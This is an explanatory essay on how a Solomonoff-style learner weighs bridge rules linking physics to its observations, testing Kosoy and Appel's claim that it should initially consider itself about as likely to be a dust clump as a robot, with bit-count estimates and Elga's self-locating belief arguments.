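# Robot or dust clump: how a learner with a universal prior locates itself in a world

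## The universal prior and the rule that ties a world to its observations

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical model of ideal learning that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. The learner receives a stream of data, treats every computer program that could have produced the stream as a possible explanation, and gives short programs more credence than long ones. In 2021 Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who work on the mathematics of idealised agents, concluded that before receiving any data, the learner should consider itself about as likely to be a random clump of dust in outer space as a robot.

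The remark is one sentence in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a long technical post that is mostly about a different kind of learner. The reason given is that physics has to connect to the learner's observations through some rule, and a rule that reads the observations off a clump of dust is about as hard to write down as one that reads them off a computer. Whether this is right depends on what such a rule contains and exactly how the length of its description determines the learner's credence.

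### Programs as hypotheses

The learner needs a measure of how complicated a hypothesis is, and it uses the length of a program. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, explain the idea with two numbers of a thousand digits each. One consists of a thousand 9s, and a one-line loop prints it. The other is random, so the shortest program that prints it has to spell out all thousand digits. The description length of a thing is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it. (Textbooks call this Kolmogorov complexity, after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov.)

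Which program is shortest depends on the programming language. For any string, however complex, someone can design a language that encodes it in a single bit. Rathmanner and Hutter rule out such languages as unnatural, though they concede that nobody has a rigorous definition of "natural", and they assume that a short interpreter exists between any two natural languages. On that assumption, switching languages changes a description length by at most the length of an interpreter. Every figure in bits therefore has an unstated margin of error, which hardly matters when two hypotheses differ by thousands of bits but matters more when two lengths are said to be about equal.

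A prior is a learner's set of credences before it has any evidence. Solomonoff's universal prior gives each program that could generate the data a weight of 2^−n, where n is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. This follows from counting if we assume that some program of at most 12 bits generates the data and treat all 4,096 strings of 12 bits as equally likely. The last two bits make no difference to a 10-bit program, so four of the strings represent the same program, and its share of the credence is 4/4,096, or 2^−10. An 8-bit program's share is 16/4,096. The limit of 12 is arbitrary, and raising it doesn't change the weights. A program's weight is also the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit.

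An example with three programs shows how the learner uses these weights. The programs' lengths are invented, and the example assumes that no other programs exist. The data begin 01010101, and the next bit is 0. The table gives each program's weight in units of 1/4,096.

| Program | Length | At the start | After 01010101 | After one more 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates 0 and 1 for ever | 10 bits | 4 | 4 | 4 |
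| Prints 01 four times, then only 1s | 12 bits | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Treats every bit as a fair coin toss | 8 bits | 16 | 1/16 | 1/32 |

The coin-tossing program, which describes no world, starts with 76 per cent of the total weight because it is short. It gives every bit a probability of one half, so its weight halves with each bit, and after eight bits it has about 1 per cent of the total. The alternating program then has 79 per cent, and the learner expects a 0 next with a probability of about 80 per cent. The 12-bit program predicted a 1, so it is ruled out when the 0 arrives, and the alternating program is left with over 99 per cent.

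The alternating program and the 12-bit program made identical predictions for the first eight bits, so the ratio of their weights stayed at four to one. That ratio comes from the two-bit difference in their lengths, and data on which the programs agree cannot change it.

Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives the same procedure in general form. The learner multiplies each predictor's weight by the probability that predictor gave to the observed bit, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. The predictors can be programs that print definite bits or programs that print probabilities. Rathmanner and Hutter note that the two versions agree up to a constant factor.

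Nobody can carry out the procedure over all programs. Some programs run forever without printing anything, and no general method can tell a slow program from one that will never print anything. More computing time would not fully solve the problem. Sterkenburg presents an argument, going back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that no computable method can learn every computable pattern. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by writing down, at each step, a bit to which the predictor gave a probability of one half or less. The sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it. Sterkenburg thinks that Solomonoff's attempt to get round this fails.

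Rathmanner and Hutter are more relaxed and treat the universal prior as a gold standard, much as searching a chess game through to its last possible move is the standard for perfect play, even though real chess programs only approximate it. This is enough for the dust puzzle, which concerns the credences that follow from the ideal prior. Applying the conclusion to a learner that someone could build would take further work.

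### What the laws of physics leave out

Suppose one of the programs computes the whole of physics. It outputs a universe, with the value of every field at every place and time, but it doesn't output the learner's next bit.

Hutter's *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2010) illustrates this with an extreme case. If the counting numbers are written in binary one after another (1, 10, 11, 100, and so on forever), the resulting string contains every finite string, so it contains a complete record of our universe if that record is finite. A very short program prints this string. As a theory of everything, the program leaves nothing out, but it predicts nothing, because using it requires knowing where we are in the string, and specifying that position takes about as many bits as the record itself.

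Ordinary physics has a mild form of the same problem. A simulation of the universe contains every camera and every speck of dust, and nothing in the equations specifies which of them the learner's data come from. Kosoy made much the same point to the host, Daniel Filan, in *14* (2022), the fourteenth episode of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research. She said that physicists state their theories in terms of quantum fields or particles, not what her eyes will see when she moves her head two degrees to the right. For this kind of learner, the laws of physics alone don't count as a hypothesis.

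Such a learner is called a Cartesian learner. Its hypotheses are about its own stream of observations, and a fixed boundary separates it from its environment. Only observations cross the boundary inwards, and only actions cross it outwards. Every hypothesis must predict the next observation, so a hypothesis about physics has to include a bridge rule, which specifies which physical quantities are the learner's observations. In the interview, Kosoy complains that the bridge rule is "something monstrous", while the physics it completes may be short and elegant.

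Hutter had already given the idea a formal shape. Let *U* be a universal computer, one that can run any program. A hypothesis is a pair of programs, *q* and *s*:

- *q* generates the universe: *U*(*q*) = *u*, where *u* is a long string that records everything that happens in it.
- *s* reads *u* and extracts the observations: *U*(*s*, *u*) = *o*.

Among the pairs whose *o* matches the observations so far, bit for bit, Hutter selects the one with the smallest Length(*q*) + Length(*s*). If Length(*s*) were left out, the rule would prefer the program that prints the counting numbers to every serious theory. Including Length(*s*) prevents this by adding the length of the enormous address needed to locate the observations in that program's output.

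Hutter picks a single matching pair, while a learner with the universal prior keeps them all and gives each a weight of roughly 2 to the minus (Length(*q*) + Length(*s*)). The formula is approximate because joining the two programs into one takes a few bits of code. It is the product of 2 to the minus Length(*q*) and 2 to the minus Length(*s*), so the weights of two hypotheses with the same physics differ only in the factor from the bridge rule.

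In Hutter's account, *s* specifies the observer's location, orientation and perceptual abilities. He imagines the observer as a video camera, perhaps mounted on a robot. We can split this bridge rule into a pointer and a decoder. The pointer specifies where and when in the world to look, and has to follow the robot if it moves. The decoder turns the physical state at that spot into bits, for example by specifying which electric charges count as a 1 and in what order to read the pixels. A pointer that takes few bits could go with a decoder that takes many, or the reverse, and the balance may differ between a camera and a cloud of grains, so the bits have to be counted in each case.

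Hutter's camera only records, but a learner that also acts needs the bridge rule to run outwards as well, from the bits it emits to the motors they drive. Kosoy and Appel's comparison between the computer and the dust mentions only the inward direction, from the world to the observations. The standard example of an acting learner is AIXI, Hutter's own model, which predicts with the universal prior and chooses actions to gain reward. AIXI treats its actions as coming from outside the world. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines a variant that tries to predict its actions and its observations by the same rules, on the grounds that an intelligent machine ought to know that its own computations obey physics. The paper reports both positive and negative results.

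### Moving complexity between the world and the rule

Only the total length counts, so a learner can often simplify its physics by complicating its bridge rule, or the reverse. The clearest illustration is Cai, a toy learner from Bensinger's *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, a post that develops Eliezer Yudkowsky's ideas.

Cai sees only colours, cyan (C), magenta (M) or yellow (Y), in groups of four. So far it has seen CYYM, CYYY, CYCM and CYYY, and it has to predict the next group. It supposes that it lives in a grid of nine tiles, each black, white or grey, where a tile affects only the tiles directly above, below and beside it. Cai takes itself to be the black tile in the middle. It reads the four colours in each group as information about the tiles to its south, west, north and east, in that order.

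Note that no tile is cyan. The colours belong to Cai's data and the shades belong to its world, so it needs a bridge rule before any theory about tiles can be right or wrong about colours. Bensinger gives it two hypotheses:

- Hypothesis A has a plain bridge rule: black looks cyan, white looks yellow, grey looks magenta. The physics is fussy. Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, except that a white tile with a white on one side and a grey on the other turns black. A black tile between two white ones turns white, unless it touches a third white tile.
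- Hypothesis B has beautifully simple physics. Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, and nothing else ever changes. The bridge rule pays for it: the same three pairings hold, except that a grey tile to the north looks cyan, as if it were black.

Both hypotheses account for all sixteen colours but make different predictions about what comes next. Bensinger thinks Cai may be unable to rule out either one without more information. He doesn't count clauses, but a crude count gives seven for A (three pairings and four clauses of physics) and five for B (three pairings, one exception and one law). A learner that simply added up the clauses might lean towards B, a world with elegant laws in which grey happens to look wrong from one direction. But clauses aren't bits, and a proper count in some programming language could favour A.

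Hutter points out that a model with the Earth at the centre describes the old planetary tables almost directly, so its *s* is simple. In a Sun-centred model, *s* has to convert positions into the view from a moving Earth. If both models fit the tables perfectly, the Sun-centred one ranks higher only if its *q* is shorter by more than the conversion adds to *s*.

Bensinger warns against going too far in either direction when trading simpler physics against a simpler bridge rule. With no limit on the bridge rule, one could claim that the universe is a single apricot and that each of its atoms has its own separate link to some complex experience. If the bridge rule must be extremely simple, the physical world ends up containing objects shaped just like one's own mental states. The universal prior avoids both extremes by counting every bit equally, whether it describes the physics or the bridge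 rule. The apricot theory has almost no physics but a huge *s*, so the prior gives it very little weight.

The dust clump is a candidate because the prior does not favour bridge rules that end at a sensible object such as a camera. Any *s* that a program can express is admissible, and only its length counts against it before the data arrive.

### The claim, in three steps

Kosoy and Appel's argument compares two hypotheses that share the same physics but have different bridge rules. In the robot hypothesis, the rule reads the observations from a computer's sensors. In the dust hypothesis, it reads them from a clump of dust. The clump has no wiring, but the rule could still decode observations from it, for example by outputting a 1 whenever one particular grain lies to the left of another.

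1. Equal cost. The bridge rule for the dust clump is about as long as the bridge rule for the computer.
2. Equal prior weight. Since the two hypotheses share *q*, and their versions of *s* are about equally long, the universal prior gives them about the same weight.
3. A need for much data. The learner starts out with many live possibilities for how its observations connect to a world, and it takes a lot of observations to sort them out.

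Kosoy and Appel offer this as an intuition and don't quantify it in bits. They use it to support the suspicion that a Cartesian learner doesn't get the proper benefit of Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations.

A small difference in the length of two rules can produce a large difference in credence. If the dust rule is one bit longer than the computer rule, the robot hypothesis starts as a two-to-one favourite. If it is twenty bits longer, the odds are roughly a million to one. Someone comparing two long programs by eye could easily miss a twenty-bit difference, so the step from length to credence needs a much closer match than "about as hard" suggests.

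The third step doesn't follow from the second alone. Even if two hypotheses start with equal weight, a little data can separate them if their predictions differ. In the table above, a single bit ruled out the 12-bit program. The sorting takes long only if the correct bridge rule is so long that it starts with far less weight than shorter rivals such as the noise program, or if a great many wrong bridge rules keep predicting the data nearly as well as the correct one.

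## What it costs to specify a computer and a dust clump

Kosoy and Appel assume that a bridge rule for a clump of dust is about as long as one for a computer. Nobody can measure the two lengths exactly, since no general method finds the shortest program for a given job. But we can estimate the lengths of the pointer and the decoder separately to see where the assumption looks safe.

### Where to look

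Hutter locates an observer by numbering stars, planets and people. He takes the current number of stars to be about 10^22 and multiplies by three to include stars that have already died. He sorts all of these by date of creation, and the Sun's number in the list takes about 75 bits to write down, because 2^75 is slightly more than 3 × 10^22. Specifying Earth among eight planets takes 3 bits, and specifying one person among 7 billion takes 33, for a total of 111 bits. Hutter admits that the factor of three is crude, but it hardly matters, because doubling the number of stars would add only one bit.

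This works only for things on one of the lists of stars, planets or people, so it can't specify a clump of dust between the stars. To compare the clump with a computer, we need a method that works for both. One that Hutter mentions is to give the observer's coordinates in space and time. He says this takes more bits "but still only very few", and doesn't give a number.

The following estimate is original to this report. It assumes that the universe is the region we can observe, a sphere with a radius of about 46 billion light years, and that the pointer picks out one cubic centimetre and one second.

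- The sphere contains about 3.6 × 10^86 cubic centimetres, so an address in space takes about 288 bits.
- The universe is about 14 billion years old, or 4.4 × 10^17 seconds, so an address in time takes about 59 bits.
- Together they take about 346 bits (the two figures are rounded up).

The total is the same whether the cell contains part of a laptop, some dust or nothing. This is the best support for the premise, and it seems to be what Kosoy has in mind. On AXRP she said that, for a Cartesian learner, being this agent rather than another agent or a clump of dust is "a completely random fact" that it has to hard-code into its hypothesis. If the learner hard-codes the fact as coordinates, she is right that the dust takes no more information to specify than the computer.

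Different assumptions would change the number of bits needed, but the computer and the dust clump would still tie. Halving the width of the cell adds three bits, so a cell the width of an atom would take about 80 more. If the universe is much larger than the part we can see, everything in it would need a longer address. If the physics program generates every possible outcome of every quantum event, the pointer also has to specify one course of events, which could take far more bits than the coordinates do. But a computer and a dust clump in the same course of events would need the same extra bits.

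Both targets also move. Earth travels round the Sun at about 30 kilometres per second, so a computer leaves a fixed one-centimetre cell in less than a millionth of a second. The pointer therefore needs an instruction to follow the matter it started with. A robot that turns corners may be slightly harder to follow than drifting dust, but a loose clump may disperse completely. Neither problem should add many bits, because the physics program has already computed the path and the pointer doesn't have to encode it.

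### How to read what is there

The pointer picks out a cubic centimetre of matter, and the decoder turns that matter into a stream of bits. The decoder must specify which physical quantities to read, in what order, how often, and how to convert each reading into a 0 or a 1.

This example compares an idealised robot with a clump of a thousand dust grains. The robot is assumed to stand still, and its camera image sits in a square memory array with 1,000 cells on each side, 100 nanometres apart. Each cell stores one bit as an electric charge. The physics program is assumed to output the amount of charge and matter at every place and time, so the decoder only has to look it up. The decoder for the dust clump checks which grains lie to the left of which. The table gives this report's own estimate of the numbers each decoder would have to contain, excluding the instructions that use them.

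| What the decoder specifies | Camera image in memory | Clump of a thousand grains |
|---|---|---|
| Which quantities | The charge in each memory cell: 125 bits | The position of each grain: 4 bits |
| In what order | Row by row: 10 bits | Largest grain first: 0 bits |
| How often | Thirty times a second: 41 bits | Once a second: 0 bits |
| How to get a 0 or 1 | 1 if the charge is above a threshold: 4 bits | 1 if a grain lies to the left of the next largest: 0 bits |
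| Total | 180 bits | 4 bits |

Lining the decoder up with the array takes 125 bits: 60 for the position of one corner to within 10 nanometres, 48 for the three angles that give the array's orientation, and 17 for a spacing accurate enough that the decoder doesn't drift off the cells by the end of a row. The 41 bits for timing keep the readings within a thousandth of a second of the camera's schedule for a day. The 4 bits for the dust set the density at which matter counts as a grain.

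The robot's decoder costs more because engineers have already decided how the memory works, and the decoder has to match their layout. The dust decoder has nothing to match. Nobody built the clump to carry a signal, so any order and any interval will do, and the shortest rule can use whatever is easiest to describe. (This holds before the learner has any data. A dust decoder that has to reproduce a given set of observations may need to contain them.)

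The dust rule's more complicated instructions could cancel its 176-bit saving. The instructions for the memory array step through a grid, compare each charge with a threshold, and print the result. The instructions for the dust have to find the boundaries between grains, then measure the grains and sort them. At 8 bits per character, 22 extra characters of ordinary code would cancel the whole saving.

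Kosoy gives another reason to think that dust could be easier to specify than the robot. On AXRP she said that the pixels of a camera are very complex to describe in terms of basic physics, while electron spins are fairly easy. She was talking about hypothetical simulators who write their output where a short rule can find it, but dust has electron spins too, and a dust decoder can read them. By her standard, then, the robot hypothesis might start with a much lower prior probability than the dust hypothesis, and "about as hard" would understate the difficulty of specifying the robot.

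The same oddity appears in *Summary of UDASSA*, which uses the universal prior to work out which observer, at which moment, you should expect to be. The essay proposes that you are more likely to be something with a short description, and acknowledges that this seems to suggest "you might be a table, or the number 3". It responds by considering only things whose nature and complexity resemble our own, a restriction that a Cartesian learner does not have.

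### Is the rule longer than the laws of physics?

Kosoy and Appel think that the bridge rule is probably longer than the laws of physics, while Hutter calls the description needed to locate an observer tiny. They are mostly talking about different parts of the rule, so their claims conflict less than they seem to.

Hutter estimates the length of a program for physics by counting pages. The equations of particle physics and gravity, with their twenty or so measured constants, fit on one page. Explaining the symbols takes a second page, and the underlying mathematics of numbers and sets takes a third. A working program would take about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes. Hutter suspects that the shortest program is perhaps a tenth of that length, which gives a range of roughly 16,000 to 160,000 bits. He calls these numbers a quick rule-of-thumb guess and lists several problems, including that the axioms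 are probably inconsistent and that the theory doesn't predict the outcomes of random events.

Even the longer pointer is small in comparison. Its 346 bits are about 2 per cent of Hutter's low figure and 0.2 per cent of his high one. (When Hutter says "tiny", he is comparing the cost of location with the differences in predictive power between theories, but it is small by either comparison.)

However, his count explicitly leaves out the observer's perceptual abilities. He includes them when he defines the program *s*, but never estimates how many bits they take, so his figures cover only the pointer, not the decoder. If Kosoy and Appel are right that the bridge rule is longer than even 16,000 bits, about 98 per cent of it must be decoder. Any disagreement between them and him is therefore about the decoder.

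The decoder's length depends largely on what the physics program outputs. Hutter imagines something like a high-resolution 3D film of the universe from beginning to end. A decoder for such a film can be simple, much like the one in the table. If we allow 100 characters of code, or 800 bits, for its instructions, the whole bridge rule for the idealised robot comes to about 1,300 bits, far below Hutter's low figure for physics.

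Kosoy starts from quantum fields, which is much harder. A quantum state assigns a number to every possible arrangement of matter but doesn't list which charges are where, so some program has to convert the state into such a list. The bridge rule would exceed Hutter's low figure only if this conversion and whatever else the idealisation leaves out took more than 14,000 bits. That could be true, but neither Hutter nor Kosoy and Appel have worked it out. Counting the conversion as part of the physics program instead would leave the total length unchanged.

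The conversion matters less to the dust puzzle than its size suggests, because the robot hypothesis and the dust hypothesis both contain it and it cancels when we compare them. The robot decoder needs it to find the charge in a memory cell, and the dust decoder needs it to find the position of a grain. Kosoy may be right that the bridge rule is monstrous, but two rules of about 20,000 bits can easily differ by 200 bits, so a large shared part is no evidence that the remaining parts are equally long.

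*Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (Leuenberger, 2017) gives a reason to expect such differences. Leuenberger extends Hutter's *s* to extract the state of a whole brain, because damage to the visual cortex changes what a person experiences even when the signals from the eyes stay the same. He notes that the extraction program can perform any computation on the universe's record, not just copy out a stretch of it. The program's length therefore depends on the kind of physical device, such as a brain or an electronic processor, and the average lengths for different kinds "could easily differ by more than a few bits".

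Leuenberger uses this against Nick Bostrom's simulation argument, which holds that if simulated people greatly outnumber real ones, we are probably simulated. Bostrom counts every person equally, while Leuenberger multiplies the number of minds on each kind of device by a factor that shrinks as more bits are needed to extract a mind. If a mind takes ten more bits to extract from a processor than from a brain, each simulated person gets about a thousandth of the weight of a real one.

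Leuenberger doesn't measure any extraction program, so this is only an argument about what to expect. But there seems to be even less reason for a memory chip and a loose clump of dust to have decoders of matching length than for a brain and a processor, which at least both process information.

### Picking out a computer by kind

The tie between the pointers depends on using coordinates, but a program could instead identify "the *n*th computer", just as Hutter's index identifies "the *n*th star". If 100 billion computers will ever exist, all made on Earth, *n* takes about 37 bits, against 346 for coordinates. This saves 309 bits, but the program also has to define "computer" in terms of physics.

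The shortcut saves bits only if the definition takes fewer than 309 bits, or about 38 characters of ordinary code. A definition that short seems unlikely, but the prior's language is that of a universal computer, so the idea of running a program is already built in, unlike the idea of a star or a speck of dust. The difficulty is recognising when a lump of matter is running a program. Hutter's index has a similar gap, since his 111 bits cover positions on the lists but not the definitions of a star, a planet and a person.

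A program can also use a much cruder kind. If only one cell in 2^k has some property, then numbering only the cells that have it saves *k* bits, minus the bits needed to describe the property. High density is one example. Ordinary matter averages about one hydrogen atom in every four cubic metres of the universe, or 4 × 10^−31 grams per cubic centimetre, so at most one cubic centimetre in about 2 × 10^30 can contain a gram or more. A pointer that numbers only those cells saves at least 100 bits, and the condition "contains at least a gram" is very short. This saving is available for a cell full of computer chip but not for a cell of loose dust.

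This is a better objection than the one about defining a computer, because "a gram" clearly takes few bits to define. But a lower mass threshold also helps the dust hypothesis. If the clump contains a millionth of a gram, numbering only the cells that contain at least that much saves at least 80 bits by the same calculation. On these figures the chip's advantage is about 20 bits, not 100, though both savings are minimums, so the true difference could be larger or smaller.

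A description can also locate dust relative to the computer. If "the *n*th computer" has a short description, so does "the spot half a metre above the *n*th computer", and most rooms contain dust. Specifying any one cubic centimetre within a cubic metre around the computer takes 20 bits. A round-number offset takes fewer.

So a short definition of a computer would also shorten the description of dust near one. Dust on a desk would take at most about 20 bits more to specify than the computer. A typical clump in outer space, which is the case Kosoy and Appel mention, would take many more because the directions from the nearest computer would be long. Even a 20-bit difference means odds of a million to one against any particular spot, though there are also a million such spots around each computer.

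### Stable registers and drifting grains

Another objection is that dust is harder to decode than computer memory. A memory cell keeps its charge between readings. It is also coarse-grained, because its charge is made up of many electrons whose individual positions don't matter. Dust grains drift and collide, so a rule that reads the same thousand grains tomorrow has to track each of them until then. The rule may also need a list giving the order of the grains. A thousand grains can be ordered in 1,000 factorial ways, so specifying an arbitrary order takes about 8,500 bits, which is far more than any saving mentioned so far.

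The objection is weaker than it seems, because description length depends on the length of the instructions, not on how much computation they cause. A loop that tracks a billion grains is hardly longer than one that tracks two. The decoder also doesn't have to predict where the grains will go, because the physics program has already computed that. The 8,500 bits are needed only if the order of the grains is arbitrary, and the decoder can instead sort them from largest to smallest with one short instruction.

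A dust decoder can also work without a definition of a grain. It could print a 1 whenever the left half of the cell contains more matter than the right half. This comparison is as coarse-grained as a voltage, and the decoder may well be shorter than any rule for reading a camera.

Stability does help the robot's decoder in one respect. Because the charges hold still, the decoder can be a thousandth of a second out and still read the right bit. If the charges changed every billionth of a second, each number in the timing rule would need about 20 more bits. Dust has no correct stream, so a badly timed dust decoder produces a different stream, which is a hypothesis of its own. Tracking and timing need many more bits only if the decoder has to produce one particular stream from the dust, which the prior by itself doesn't require.

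### The choice of language

All these figures also depend on the choice of programming language, and the uncertainty from that choice may be larger than the gap between the two rules.

Suppose an interpreter for language B takes *a* bits when written in language A, and an interpreter for A takes *b* bits when written in B. Moving from B to A can lengthen one of our two rules by up to *a* bits and shorten the other by up to *b*, so the gap between them can change by as much as *a* + *b*. If each interpreter takes 500 bits, the robot's rule could go from 300 bits shorter than the dust's to 700 bits longer.

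The first of two decent replies is that any actual learner has to use some particular language, and once its designers have chosen one, both lengths are definite numbers. Leuenberger similarly suggests that researchers could settle the unknown constants by agreeing on one standard machine. Leuenberger would replace the traditional Turing machine with a mechanism better suited to generating networks, since both space-time and minds seem to be structured as networks. Agreeing on a machine would make the question answerable, but it wouldn't show that the chosen machine is a fair way to compare computers and dust.

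The other reply is that *a* + *b* is a worst case. The two rules share most of their vocabulary, such as distances, densities, loops and comparisons. A language that needs many bits to express these terms makes both rules longer, and an ordinary language not designed around chips or dust should change the gap by much less than 1,000 bits. This is plausible but unproven, and the change could still be, say, 50 bits.

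If the choice of language can outweigh the difference in length between the two rules, then Kosoy and Appel can't claim that the rules are about equally long in general, and their critics can't claim that the robot's rule is shorter.

### How large a gap would defeat the claim?

A gap of three bits gives odds of eight to one, which someone could still loosely call "about equal". Ten bits give odds of about a thousand to one, so a gap of ten bits in either direction between one robot rule and one dust rule is enough to refute the claim. If the robot rule is compared with many dust rules together, the gap in the robot's favour needed to refute the claim grows by one bit each time the number of dust rules doubles.

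Ten bits is little more than one character of code, and the estimates above are far less precise than that. The instructions for finding grains might take 100 bits or 1,000. The definition of a computer might take fewer than 309 bits or many thousands. When Kosoy discussed the simulators on AXRP, she gave the example of a hundred-bit saving, which she thought could leave an AI practically certain that it was in a simulation. To establish the premise, someone would have to choose a language, write out both rules in full and show that their shortest versions differ by only a few bits.

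## From equal cost to equal probability

Suppose someone did write out both rules and found that their shortest versions had exactly the same length. How likely the learner is to be a robot would still depend on what we compare. Equal length guarantees a tie between one particular robot and one particular clump, but not between all robots and all clumps, or between the effects that the robot and dust hypotheses have on the learner's forecasts.

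In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel probably meant one robot and one clump, since they compare "the computer" with "the dust clump" when they give their reason. On that reading, equal length gives equal weight, as the second step of their argument requires. Their remark doesn't follow if it is read as a claim about dust in general, or about what the learner expects to see, though it would be easy to read it either way.

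### Every robot against every clump

If every bridge rule has the same length, each hypothesis has the same weight. The universe contains far more dust than computers, so the dust hypotheses together have nearly all the weight.

A rough count, original to this report, shows the size of the imbalance. At the average density used above, the observable universe contains about 1.4 × 10^56 grams of ordinary matter. If a millionth of it is dust, which is probably too little, and each gram of dust counts as one clump, there are about 10^50 clumps, against the 100 billion computers assumed earlier. The odds are then about 10^39 to one in favour of dust, equivalent to a difference of 130 bits between two single rules. Counting starting times as well would make the odds more extreme, since a pointer has many more moments to start from in a clump that drifts for millions of years than in a laptop.

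Computers could make up the difference if "computer" has a short definition. If the definition takes *D* bits, a program can number all the computers with 37 bits each, so each one's pointer has a weight of 2^−(*D* + 37). There are about 2^37 computers, so their number cancels out and their total weight is about 2^−*D*. The clumps, located by 346-bit coordinates, have a total weight of about 2^−180. If the decoders are equally long, computers outweigh dust only if *D* is below about 180 bits, which is a tighter limit than the 309 bits found earlier. A short definition of a dust clump would tighten it further.

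So "equally likely" is wrong if the claim is about robots and dust in general. If every rule took the same number of bits to specify, the learner would almost certainly be a dust clump.

### What the dust adds to the forecasts

Being almost certain that it is dust has almost no effect on what the learner predicts. The learner's forecast is a weighted average. If hypothesis *i* has weight *w*ᵢ and gives the next bit a probability *p*ᵢ of being 1, the forecast is the sum of the *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ divided by the sum of the *w*ᵢ. We can therefore measure the dust's influence by deleting every dust hypothesis and seeing how far the forecast moves.

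It barely moves, because the noise program already makes the same predictions much more cheaply. This argument is also original to this report, and it makes three assumptions:

- The noise program takes 20 bits.
- The physics program takes at least 16,000 bits, the low figure from Hutter's page count.
- No valid program is the beginning of another valid program. This is a standard condition that stops the weights from adding up to more than one.

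Every dust hypothesis starts with the physics program. The weights of the bridge rules that could follow it add up to at most one, however many there are, so all the dust hypotheses together weigh at most 2^−16,000. That total includes all 10^50 clumps and every possible way of decoding them. The noise program weighs 2^−20, which is at least 2^15,980 times as much as all the dust hypotheses combined.

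The robot hypotheses start with the same low prior weight as the dust hypotheses, since they contain the same physics. But as data arrive, the correct robot rule gains weight relative to the noise program because it predicts patterns that the noise program misses. Typical dust rules don't predict these patterns, so they don't gain weight in this way.

If eight dust rules of equal length predict the eight possible strings for the first three bits, from 000 to 111, then four of them predict a 0 first and four predict a 1. If a 0 arrives, four survive, and two of those predict a 0 next. As a group, they give 0 and 1 equal probability at each bit and lose half their weight each time, just as a single program that tosses a coin does. (If the physics program outputs probabilities instead of one definite history, a single dust rule can do the same.) The dust therefore stays about as far behind the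 noise program as it started. Decoders that fit the data by chance or by design are exceptions and need separate treatment.

Real dust doesn't behave quite like a fair coin. The decoder described earlier gets 999 bits from each reading of a thousand grains. Slowly drifting grains hardly move in the one second between readings, so the next batch of bits would be nearly a copy of the first. The noise program would predict that stream badly, but another short program could toss a coin 999 times and then keep repeating the results with occasional errors. That program might take 200 bits, still far fewer than 16,000. A learner that received such a stream would give much more credence to this short imitation than to a universe with dust in it.

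The argument works for any clump whose output consists of simple statistics plus chance, because a program can imitate the statistics without computing a world. It would fail for a clump whose motion contained an intricate pattern that only physics could explain, but such a clump would be unusual.

This is consistent with Kosoy and Appel's claim that Solomonoff induction is extremely effective at getting rid of "junk hypotheses". They worry about the small group of hypotheses left over, which all predict fairly well and may take a long time to separate. A typical dust clump never gets into that group, so it is a poor illustration of why learning might be slow.

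### Can a predictor consider itself dust?

A Cartesian learner outputs probabilities for its next observation, but never a probability that it is dust. To get that probability, someone outside the learner has to sort its programs into robot hypotheses, dust hypotheses and the rest, then add up the weights in each group.

The sorting depends partly on who does it. Hutter's pairs are already divided into *q* and *s*, but the shortest program that prints a given stream may mix the two so that no part of it counts as a pointer. And if a dust rule gives every bit a probability of one half, it makes the same forecasts as the noise program. The learner then cannot test which of the two is true, and it has no use for knowing.

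Kosoy and Appel also discuss theories of origins, such as evolution. They write that a Cartesian agent takes its own existence as axiomatic, so the question of where it came from is meaningless to it. If so, it's hard to see how the agent could wonder whether it is a robot or a dust clump. Their remark about dust makes more sense as an outsider's description of the prior than as a description of what the learner believes.

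Dust hypotheses on which a learner's actions have no effect don't change what it chooses, because they add the same amount to the expected reward of every option. Suppose a learner gives 99 per cent of its credence to such hypotheses, with an expected reward of 0.5 whatever it does, and the remaining 1 per cent to the robot hypothesis, on which turning left earns a reward of 1 and turning right earns 0. The expected reward is 0.505 for left and 0.495 for right, so the learner turns left, just as it would if it were certain to be a robot. A dust hypothesis could still affect the choice if its bridge rule also mapped the learner's actions to movements of the grains, and those movements changed what it observed next.

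### Elga's case for indifference

People, unlike Cartesian learners, can wonder who or where they are, and philosophers have a principle for such cases that looks a lot like Kosoy and Appel's remark. *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (Elga, 2004) introduces it with a story. Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from a battlestation on the moon when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies. The Force writes that it has created an exact duplicate of him in a replica of the station, and that the duplicate is reading the same message. The duplicate will be tortured if he doesn't surrender.

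Elga thinks Dr. Evil should now give equal credence to being the duplicate and to being Dr. Evil, and so he should surrender. Elga's general rule is that "similar centered worlds deserve equal credence". A centred world is a possible world with one individual and one time marked in it, so it specifies a complete predicament. Two centred worlds are similar if they belong to the same possible world and the marked individuals' experiences give them no way to tell their situations apart.

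The requirement of a single possible world is essential because without it, you would have to give as much credence to being a brain in a vat in some other possible world as to being an ordinary person in this one, which Elga calls absurd. He allows a default bias against hypotheses on which the world is very different from what you thought, but not against hypotheses that only change your place in a world you already accept. In a story he takes from Hartry Field, a maintenance man dusts some brains in vats and notices that they are all receiving the experience of a maintenance man dusting brains in vats. If the man is sure that some of the brains are in the same state as he is, he should take seriously the possibility that he is one of them.

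To argue for equal credence, Elga adds a coin. Al goes to sleep, and researchers toss a coin with a 10 per cent chance of landing heads. Whatever the result, they duplicate him, and in the morning both people wake up in indistinguishable states. Al knows the whole procedure in advance. The argument has three premises about what he should believe when he wakes up:

1. His credence in heads should be 10 per cent, because he has learned nothing about the coin.
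2. His credence in heads, given that he is Al, should also be 10 per cent, because the duplication happens in the same way after either result.
3. His credence in heads should still be 10 per cent given that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

By premise 2, "heads and I'm Al" has one ninth of the credence of "tails and I'm Al". By premise 3, it also has one ninth of the credence of "tails and I'm the duplicate". The two tails possibilities therefore have equal credence. By premise 1, they add up to 90 per cent, so each gets 45 per cent. "Heads and I'm Al" gets one ninth of that, which is 5 per cent, and "heads and I'm the duplicate" gets the remaining 5 per cent.

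| | Al | Duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 5% | 5% |
| Tails | 45% | 45% |

Each column adds up to 50 per cent, as the principle requires.

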